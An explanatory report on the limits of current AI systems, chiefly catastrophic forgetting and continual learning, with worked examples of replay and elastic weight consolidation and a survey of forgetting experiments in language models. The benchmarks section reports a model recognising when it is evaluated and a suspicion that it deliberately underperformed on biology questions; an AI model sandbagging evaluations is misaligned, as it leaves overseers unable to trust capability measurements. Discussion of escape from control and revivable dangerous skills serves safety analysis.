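# The limits of current AI systems: forgetting, response time, automated research and reliability in complex environments

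## The four limits and how today's systems work

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, computer code and commands to other software. They underlie the most capable AI systems of late 2026, which solve research-level mathematics problems and carry out whole software projects. These systems have four weaknesses. They lose old skills when developers train them on new material, and they learn little from experience in use. They respond too slowly for environments that keep changing. They need people to decide which research is worth doing. They fail on long or messy jobs in ways that nobody can predict from their best performances. Some of these systems could also help someone do serious harm, and informed people disagree about how much the weaknesses limit that danger.

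### Training, weights and context

A neural network consists of many connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, which repeatedly predicts the next piece. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. This process stores grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving skill in weights across the network.

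The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic scoring requires a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a computer can check quickly. This is a common explanation for why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

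Then the developer freezes the weights and puts the model into service. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praise from a user doesn't change a chatbot's weights. The article adds that this is useful, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback. Freezing also leaves the model's knowledge out of date. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' own specifications, OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with a knowledge cutoff of 18 May 2026, so its knowledge was already about six months old at release.

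Newer information reaches the model through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-6.2 Astra's window holds 1.05 million tokens, or about thirteen novels, based on Transformer's estimate that two million tokens make 25. A model can pick up a task from a few examples in the window with no change to its weights, an ability that OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. Products also keep notes or documents in a separate database and copy them into the window when they seem relevant. For example, an assistant that remembers your nut allergy in a later conversation has read a stored note about it, and if the note is deleted, the assistant has no record of the allergy.

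Some methods train a small set of added weights while the main model stays frozen. Low-rank adaptation does this and works for modest updates, but poorly for large changes of skill. Google Research's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use. Researchers disagree about whether such methods are necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Other researchers think that will take a major overhaul of the algorithms or an entirely new type of model.

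### Agents and harnesses

A model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again. Software called the harness connects the model to the tools. If the job is to repair a faulty program, the harness first places the instruction and a list of available tools in the context window. The model writes a request to open a file, and the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the window. The model then writes a correction and a request to run a test, and the harness runs the test and adds the error message. This continues until the model writes that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

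The harness also determines what to keep when the window fills up and whether to use more models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, can direct several copies of a cheaper model working in parallel. A model can work only with what the harness gives it. If the harness discards the note that a repair failed, the model may well try it again. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and a weakness that appears with one harness may be smaller with another.

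### The four limits

Forgetting and weak adaptation are both failures of continual learning, which means gaining new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones. Further training can sharply damage a network's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Without further training, the system can improve only by using its notes.

Response time, or response latency, is the gap between an observation and the model's answer to it. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes at once, but a system that deliberates for twenty seconds may make a good decision for a situation that has already changed. Current models are prone to such delays because they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers cannot turn this reasoning off on several of the newest ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always uses it, and the lowest setting on GPT-6.2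 Astra is "low" rather than "none". TecAdmin lists a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price.

Automated research is the limit that needs the most careful wording, because AI systems already do much of the work of research. They lack research judgment, or have less of it, meaning the skill of choosing questions, designing informative experiments and telling sound results from unsound ones. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether a model can speed up AI development, the model has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy. Someone else has chosen that goal, so a high score is impressive but doesn't show whether the model would have picked a goal worth reaching.

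Reliability in complex environments means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from whether it can succeed at all. An assistant that books nine trips perfectly and puts the tenth in the wrong month can book trips, but you might not let it book yours without checking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded in 96% of its attempts at sorting parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. That is a real achievement in a physical setting, but it also means one failure in every 25 attempts, and how much harm those failures do depends on whether anyone catches them.

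A system can have any one of these limits without the others. A chess program with fixed weights can be fast and reliable but learn nothing from its opponents. A system that learns on the job can still be inconsistent, as a talented apprentice can. Slow answers hardly matter in pure mathematics, because the problem does not change while the solver works. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that has models solve tasks in unfamiliar environments, a high efficiency score does not require quick responses. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. That baseline counts actions, so a system could do very well against it while taking far longer than a person over each move.

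The limits interact. A system that cannot learn from its mistakes is more likely to repeat them, which makes it less reliable. Longer reasoning tends to improve answers but delays them, so a developer can ease one limit by making another worse.

### How strong the systems are

Current AI systems are generally strong despite these limits. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, and Anthropic reports that it scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within nine days of each other. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half months after an earlier flagship. By the company's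 own figures, Astra beats that model by 5.2 points on a benchmark of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost (*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (*AI #196*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

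The proof also fits the pattern of the four limits. The problem did not change during the work, and the checker would have rejected any false step, so slowness and unreliability did little harm. Judgment came at least partly from a person. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge said publicly that he had guided Claude towards the right approach and that it surprised him near the end. This one case doesn't show how far Claude would have got without him.

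### Dangerous capability and two intuitions about it

Dangerous capability is the ability to cause severe harm independently or to greatly help a malicious person do so, for example through cyberattack, biological weapons or escape from human control. Developers grade their models for this, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High threshold and a Critical one above it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's rating of both its November models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that it rates High in AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI development. This rating matters for the others because a system that speeds up AI research could help remove the limits discussed here.

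One intuition is that these limits delay severe harm. On this view, causing such harm is usually a long and messy project in which the plan meets obstacles, defenders respond, and materials fail to turn up. A system that cannot learn from the defenders' last move and that fails unpredictably will probably give itself away or get stuck, and one that needs people to steer its research cannot start a runaway process of self-improvement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. The Riemann proof does not necessarily contradict this view. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics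 and coding, so a model could settle a famous conjecture and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The opposite view is that the limits hide how close the danger is, because people who see an assistant mismanage a calendar conclude that it could not do anything serious. A criminal could still use such a system by supplying the judgment himself, letting it try a thousand times and using the one attempt that works. Mowshowitz has argued that language models stuck at roughly their current level without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, compared the Riemann proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

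People who hold the second view also doubt that the limits will last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026.

Much of the disagreement is about which of the missing skills a particular harm requires. The first intuition is most persuasive for an AI system that would have to act alone for months against people trying to stop it, and much weaker when a skilled person directs the system and failed attempts have no consequences.

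### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a network must lose old skills under certain assumptions, but not how much a commercial model that violates some of them will lose. Controlled experiments can identify causes because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, but they often use small models. Transformer observes that most continual-learning research uses systems far smaller than a commercial product.

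Benchmarks test many models on the same tasks and allow comparison over time. They favour tasks that someone can grade, and the grades are less reliable than they look. On biological tests, OpenAI found little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. OpenAI also reports that the newer model shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated, and Mowshowitz suspects that it deliberately underperformed on the biology questions. If he is right, the scores understate the model's ability.

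A laboratory's internal records are valuable for judging automated research because they cover real work that outsiders never see. But the laboratory decides what to count and what to publish, and it has products to sell. Incidents prove that something can happen outside a planned test, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, since nobody has a full count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong. Forecasts show how informed people weigh all the other evidence, but they can be scored only if their wording is precise. Douglas's prediction has a date, but people could argue for years about what counts as "satisfying".

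## Why new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting results from how training changes a model's weights. The loss is a number that measures the model's error on its training examples, and it is zero when every answer is exactly right. For each weight, training computes how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Training then moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

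Only the current examples enter this calculation. If a network has learned task A and now trains on task B, nothing in the procedure checks what happens to A, although both tasks use the same weights. For a small step on B, the loss on A changes by about

change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two tasks. The dot means multiplying the two gradients' entries for each weight and adding the results. The sum is positive when both tasks need similar changes, so training on B also improves A, and negative when they need opposing changes, so A gets worse. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls the helpful case transfer and the harmful one interference.

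The formula is an approximation. If the network has solved A perfectly, A's gradient is zero and the formula predicts no damage, even though new training can still cause some. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives the exact expression, which adds a term for how sharply A's loss curves upward around the solution. For the same change in weights, a flatter curve means less forgetting, as *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) also found.

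### An example with two weights

Take a model that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0. If the loss is half the squared error, then

L_A = ½(w₁ − 1)² and L_B = ½(w₁ + w₂)²

Suppose training on A has produced the weights (1, 0). With these weights, the model gives the right answer on A, but on B it gives 1 instead of 0.

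We now train on B alone with a step size of 0.1. Both weights affect B's output equally, so B's gradient is (1, 1) and the first step leads to (0.9, −0.1). A's loss rises from 0 to 0.005, entirely because of the curvature. The gradients now conflict: A's is (−0.1, 0) and B's is (0.8, 0.8), so their dot product is −0.08. By the formula, the next step should add 0.008 to A's loss. It actually adds 0.0112, and the difference is due to curvature.

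The two weights keep falling together until they add up to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now solves B, but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. This drop was avoidable, because the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks.

Training on B missed (1, −1) because many pairs of weights solve B, and training stopped at the pair closest to its starting point. From (1, 0), the distance to (0.5, −0.5) is about 0.71, while the distance to (1, −1) is 1. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses the general property that, when a linear model has more weights than its examples can determine, training on a task ends at the solution nearest to the starting point.

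You can predict the damage in advance. In the example, a step along B's gradient moves A's output half as far as B's, so when B's output falls by the required 1, A's falls by 0.5. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) attempts this kind of prediction for neural networks by comparing how the weights affect the outputs on each task before any training on B.

Forgetting can be worst when the old and new tasks are partly similar. Evron and colleagues studied pairs of tasks, A and B, that a single set of weights can solve. If the inputs of the two tasks point in the same direction, solving A also solves B, so there is nothing to overwrite. If they are at right angles, training on B doesn't change the output on A. Forgetting after one pass is worst at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1). They also constructed long sequences of tasks in which a model that sees each task once forgets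 almost everything, even though one set of weights would solve them all.

A large network is much harder to analyse, because training also changes the internal features it computes from its input. Störk reports that predictions which treat those features as fixed can correlate with actual forgetting at only about 0.4 in deeper networks. His exact expression avoids this problem, but it requires the weights after training on B, so it can explain forgetting only after it has happened. Forgetting also depends on the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues found in *Retaining by Doing* (2026) that reinforcement learning made language models forget less than supervised fine-tuning did.

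### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which researchers call replay or rehearsal. In the example, each step then uses the sum of both tasks' gradients. The first step is the same as before, to (0.9, −0.1). On the next step, B's gradient lowers both weights by 0.08 and A's gradient raises w₁ by 0.01, which gives (0.83, −0.18). A's gradient never changes w₂, so w₂ continues to fall while w₁ eventually rises back towards 1. The weights settle at (1, −1).

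Alternating between the tasks also works, but more slowly. If you train fully on A again, then on B, and so on, the error on A after each round on B is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting shrinks towards zero whenever a limited set of tasks repeats, in a fixed cycle or at random, provided one set of weights can solve them all.

Keeping the old data is difficult. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) object in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that the stored material has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Riemer and colleagues instead used a fixed-size store in which every example seen so far has an equal chance of being kept, but each task's share shrinks as tasks accumulate. Privacy can rule out storage, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models.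 A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may never have had the original data.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no old examples during the new training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed it as a way to hold each weight near its old value with a force that depends on how much the old task relies on it. While the network learns B, it minimises

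L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, λ sets how much A matters relative to B, and Σᵢ means a sum over all the weights. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information on A, which measures how much the model's output on A would change if that weight changed slightly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

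In the example, A's input is (1, 0), so its output moves one for one with w₁ and does not depend on w₂ at all. With this loss, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. The old weights are (1, 0), and the formula becomes

L(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

Neither term can fall below zero. The second is zero only if w₁ = 1, and then the first is zero only if w₂ = −1. So for any positive λ, training ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

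The springs need to differ in stiffness. If they were equally stiff and λ were 1, training would end at about (0.67, −0.33). The output would be 0.67 on A and 0.33 on B, so the model would get both wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They made each new task by choosing one way to shuffle the pixels and applying it to every image. Training without a penalty destroyed the old skill. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of it but prevented the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

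EWC does well on the two-weight example partly because of the order of the tasks. If the network learns B before A, EWC fails. The weights (0, 0) already solve B, and both weights affect B's output, so F₁ and F₂ are both 1. With λ at 1, training on A ends at (0.5, 0), and both tasks' outputs are wrong by 0.5. w₁ could have risen to 1 without harming B if w₂ had fallen by the same amount, but EWC keeps only one number per weight, so it can't account for this relationship. The full Fisher information matrix records such relationships, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, which would be an enormous number in a real network.

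Larger tests show that EWC helps, but only partly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn and scored it out of 10, where 10 meant playing every game at human level. With plain training, the score never rose above 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it could play several, though not as well as ten separate networks. The researchers then changed a trained network's weights only in ways that should not have affected its play, according to their Fisher estimate. Its scores fell anyway, so the estimate had understated the importance of some weights.

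The way the estimate is computed also matters, as van de Ven (2025) showed in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. He split a standard set of small photographs into five tasks and ran each method 30 times. Average final accuracy was about 70% without EWC, 83% with EWC using a common shortcut for the Fisher information, and 85% with EWC using the exact calculation. On handwritten digits, EWC raised accuracy from 85% to 99% whichever way he computed the Fisher information. Both tests were fairly easy because the network had a separate output layer for each task and did not have to identify the task.

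### Adding separate capacity

The most direct way to protect an old skill is to freeze the old weights and train new ones for the new task. In the example, the old weights stay at (1, 0), and a third weight, w₃, contributes to the output only on task B. The old weights give 1 on B, so training sets w₃ to −1 to bring the total to 0. On A, w₃ is switched off, so the output is still 1. Low-rank adaptation can work this way in language models if the developer trains a separate set of added weights for each task.

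Deciding when to switch w₃ on is easy if the user labels every request, but much harder if requests are unlabelled or need both skills at once. Chen, Sun and colleagues add that separate modules take up more room as tasks accumulate and transfer less knowledge between tasks.

A network may also already have spare capacity. Task A does not depend on w₂, so training on B can change w₂ alone and reach (1, −1) without affecting performance on A. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) generalises this by removing from each update the part that would alter the network's response to old inputs.

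But a model can run out of spare capacity. Suppose it must also learn a task C with the input (0, 1) and the target 1. C requires w₂ to be 1, but A and B together require it to be −1. No pair of weights can solve all three tasks, so replay and EWC can at best find a compromise. Another weight would help, but extra weights alone would not be enough if two tasks required different answers to the same input, because the model would also need some clue about which task it is doing.

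### The first experiments and the comparison with brains

Psychologists found the problem while trying to model human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the "ones" addition facts, such as 1 + 4, until it answered them correctly. After they trained it on the "twos", it could no longer answer the ones. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that they then imitated a classic experiment on human memory more closely and again found abrupt rather than gradual forgetting. Roger Ratcliff reported similar failures in 1990 across networks of several types and sizes.

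People forget too, but learning to add two rarely makes a child forget how to add one. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation now called complementary learning systems. On their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records particular experiences quickly and keeps them distinct. It later replays them to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which changes slowly and mixes new experiences with old ones. The neocortex can then find what many experiences have in common without one recent event overwriting the rest. This would also explain why damage to the hippocampus can remove recent memories while sparing much older ones. Replay in neural networks is essentially the same idea.

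The other two remedies also have counterparts in the brain. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the idea for EWC from experiments on mice, in which learning a skill enlarges some of the tiny spines where neurons connect. Those spines persist while the animal learns other things, and erasing them removes the skill. Separate capacity has some support from work by Cichon and Gan, described in *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference*. They found that two movement tasks enlarged spines on separate branches of the same kind of neuron. This evidence shows that lifelong learning without severe forgetting is physically possible, though it doesn't prove that a network needs to copy the brain.

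Any such system, biological or artificial, has to be stable enough to keep what it knows and plastic enough to learn. Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg called this the stability–plasticity dilemma in the 1980s. In the equal-spring version of the example, λ controls this trade-off. As λ approaches zero, the weights end up near (0.5, −0.5), which solves B but spoils A. As λ becomes very large, they stay near (1, 0), which preserves A but leaves B unlearned. The better remedies avoid part of the trade-off by finding changes that help the new task without affecting the old one.

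### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose the ability to learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this separate failure in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks on long sequences of tasks and measured only how well each network learned the newest one. With standard methods, performance on new tasks gradually declined until the networks learned no better than a shallow network, which has far less capacity to build up useful features.

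A small change to the example shows one way this can happen. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Suppose the two-weight model is such a unit and earlier training has left its weights at (−1, −1). Its output on task A is 0, although the target is 1. A slight change to either weight leaves the sum negative and the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and training on A never moves the weights. The weights (1, −1) still solve both tasks, but gradient descent can't reach them from (−1, −1).

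Replaying old examples or protecting old weights does not revive such a unit. Dohare and colleagues had more success by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. Their result also means that a system that never forgot anything might still slowly stop learning.

### Erased or no longer triggered

When a network fails at something it used to do, the skill may be gone from its weights, or it may be intact but unused. In the example with the extra weight, if w₁ and w₂ stay at (1, 0) but a faulty switch turns w₃ on during task A, the output is 0 instead of 1. Everything the model learned about A is still in its weights, so correcting the switch immediately restores the correct output. The model that trained on B alone also gets A wrong, but its weights have changed to (0.5, −0.5) and it has no switch to correct.

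The theory doesn't distinguish between these cases because it defines forgetting by performance. In Störk's most general version, forgetting a fully learned task equals half the average squared change in the network's outputs on that task's data. By this measure, two networks with the same outputs have forgotten equally, regardless of what each retains internally.

An older approach is to measure savings, meaning how much less training a network needs to relearn something than it needed the first time. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes how Hetherington used this measure on networks that had first trained on a large body of similar material. Fast relearning suggests that something survived, but it doesn't show exactly what. At (0.5, −0.5), the two-weight model has lost the skill of doing A, but it is still halfway to the right answer, so it starts relearning from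 a better position than a model at (0, 0).

Recovering a skill without changing the weights is stronger evidence that the skill survived. If a language model fails a task after fine-tuning but succeeds when the request is reworded, its weights must still support the skill. Failing to recover the skill is weaker evidence that it is gone, since the tester may not have found the right wording. This uncertainty also matters for safety, because training that appears to remove a dangerous skill may only stop the model from using it, and someone may be able to bring it back.

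## Training experiments that measure forgetting in language models

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a language model, training it further on something else and testing it again. After the further training, some models score no better than guessing on a standard knowledge test, while others lose almost nothing. Much of the difference seems to depend on how varied the new training data is and whether the model itself wrote the answers in it.

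### Five writing tasks in a row

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first such tests on models that generate text. The researchers trained open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, holding empathetic dialogues, asking questions about a passage, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. The training data for each task included no examples from the earlier ones.

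The models got better at the new tasks, but BLOOMZ, the main model in the study, lost a good deal of its earlier knowledge and skill. The 7.1-billion-parameter version fell from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects where blind guessing gives about 25%. Its reading comprehension score fell from 48.8% to 33.1%, and its reasoning score from 59.2% to 49.2%.

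Larger models appeared to forget more. On MMLU, the average loss over the five stages was 9.5% of the starting score for the smallest BLOOMZ and 18.4% for the largest. However, the smallest started at 27.2%, only about two points above random guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' better starting scores may explain the pattern.

Comparing Meta's LLaMA with Alpaca, a version of it already fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, is more informative. After the five tasks, LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, and Alpaca's from 39.3% to 29.9%. The earlier varied training seems to have reduced Alpaca's forgetting. However, the study tested only one order of tasks, and few developers would spend days training a product only on headlines.

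### Counting lost answers one at a time

An average score can hide forgetting. If a model forgets the capital of Peru but learns the capital of Chad, its geography score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) therefore compares answers question by question. It counts a right answer that becomes wrong as forgetting, and a wrong answer that becomes right as backward transfer.

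Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 70 afterwards. If 18 right answers became wrong and 8 wrong answers became right, the model has forgotten 18% of the test, although its score fell by only 10 percentage points.

Some of those 18 answers were only lucky guesses in the first place. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number of such accidental losses as

accidental losses = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

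Here a is the share of right answers before training, b is the share afterwards, and k is the number of options. With four options, guesses are wrong three times as often as they are right, so the 20 wrong answers before training suggest about 6.7 lucky guesses. If the model gets 30% of these wrong afterwards, the same rate as for the whole test, 2 of the losses are accidental, and the corrected figure for forgetting is 16%.

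This correction is probably too small, so the corrected figures may still overstate forgetting somewhat. If the model still has to guess on those 6.7 questions, it will get three quarters of them wrong rather than 30%, which makes 5 accidental losses.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of published models, each pair being a model before and after a stage of training. They used 12 benchmarks covering about 100 subjects, and they call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and few gains elsewhere. Instruction tuning, which teaches a raw model to respond to requests, improved mathematics but also caused low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses in culture and factual knowledge. Training raw models to reason step by step gave larger gains in mathematics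 and logic and usually caused little forgetting, although losses were high for culture.

In models that had already been instruction-tuned, a small amount of reasoning training caused little forgetting or improvement. After large amounts, the OpenThinker models, trained on several subjects, showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, showed consistently high forgetting. At most stages of training, larger models forgot less, whereas in Luo and colleagues' experiment they forgot more.

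Harmon and colleagues' paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The two versions share a title, all four authors and their main findings, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Both report far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than the continual-learning literature had suggested.

That conclusion is compatible with the 2023 results, because Luo and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time, while commercial developers usually mix many kinds of material. But Harmon and colleagues compared released models, whose developers had chosen the data and presumably discarded versions that forgot too much, so their comparison can't establish what prevented the forgetting. They also found no single factor that explained the results of heavy reasoning training.

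Some of the measured forgetting is also a failure to use knowledge that the model still has. A coding model asked about a US president might put its answer inside program code. Other models gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. Luo and colleagues' results may reflect the same problem, since one model ended at 20.1% on MMLU, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing.

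### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The most consistent finding from controlled experiments is that supervised fine-tuning causes much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using one of three tasks in each run: following instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a total. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a much larger Llama model as examples.

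The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the target task, and "loss" is the average drop on the other tests, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
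| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning did better on the instruction task but caused more forgetting. In further experiments, smaller training steps reduced the forgetting but prevented the model from reaching the same score on the target task. The worst forgetting appeared in a separate conversation test, in which a judge compares the model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, none after supervised fine-tuning on the Countdown puzzle, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle.

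#### Closeness to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes the model's behaviour less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single prompt it is

KL = Σ P(y) log (P(y)/Q(y))

Here P(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, Q(y) is the same probability for the fine-tuned model, and Σ means a sum over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the fine-tuned model almost never gives answers that the original often gave. Shenfeld and colleagues average the divergence over prompts from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without any old data.

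Suppose you ask a model for two plus two. It writes "4" 60% of the time, "four" 20% of the time and something wrong the other 20%. One way to improve it is to raise both correct answers in proportion, to 72% and 24%, which leaves 4% for errors. The KL divergence is then about 0.18. Another way is to make it write "four" 92% of the time and "4" 4% of the time. The error rate is again 4%, but the divergence is about 1.64.

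Reinforcement learning tends to produce the small change. The model samples its own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely, so a correct answer it already preferred stays preferred. Supervised fine-tuning on a textbook that always spells out numbers would produce the large change, even though "4" was already correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a basic form of reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. They measure closeness by the KL divergence with P and Q exchanged.

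In the main experiments, researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on older skills hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same difference in simulation.

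To test the explanation, the researchers used a network small enough to train many times. It could already classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on whether digits were odd or even, and measured forgetting by how much worse it became at classifying clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, even with the Fisher weighting that elastic weight consolidation uses. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

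For the digit network, the researchers also worked out which set of correct labels would give the smallest possible divergence and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence, at least in the small system, that the choice of target answers matters more than the training method.

#### Training on the model's own answers

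Chen and colleagues agree that the source of the training answers is the deciding factor in forgetting. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their runs. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement method also forgot little, although they learned less.

The answers have to come from the current version of the model. Chen and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama generate answers to MMLU questions once, before training, and then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. It lost 34.6 points on the other tests, more than the 28.9 it lost by copying the larger model. In tests on two Qwen models, generating fresh answers before each pass through the questions removed most or all of the forgetting. This takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

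These experiments also show that closeness only partly explains forgetting. The Llama that trained on its own old answers had a smaller KL divergence (39.3) than the one that copied the larger model (48.4), but it forgot more. Across the runs Chen and colleagues checked, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

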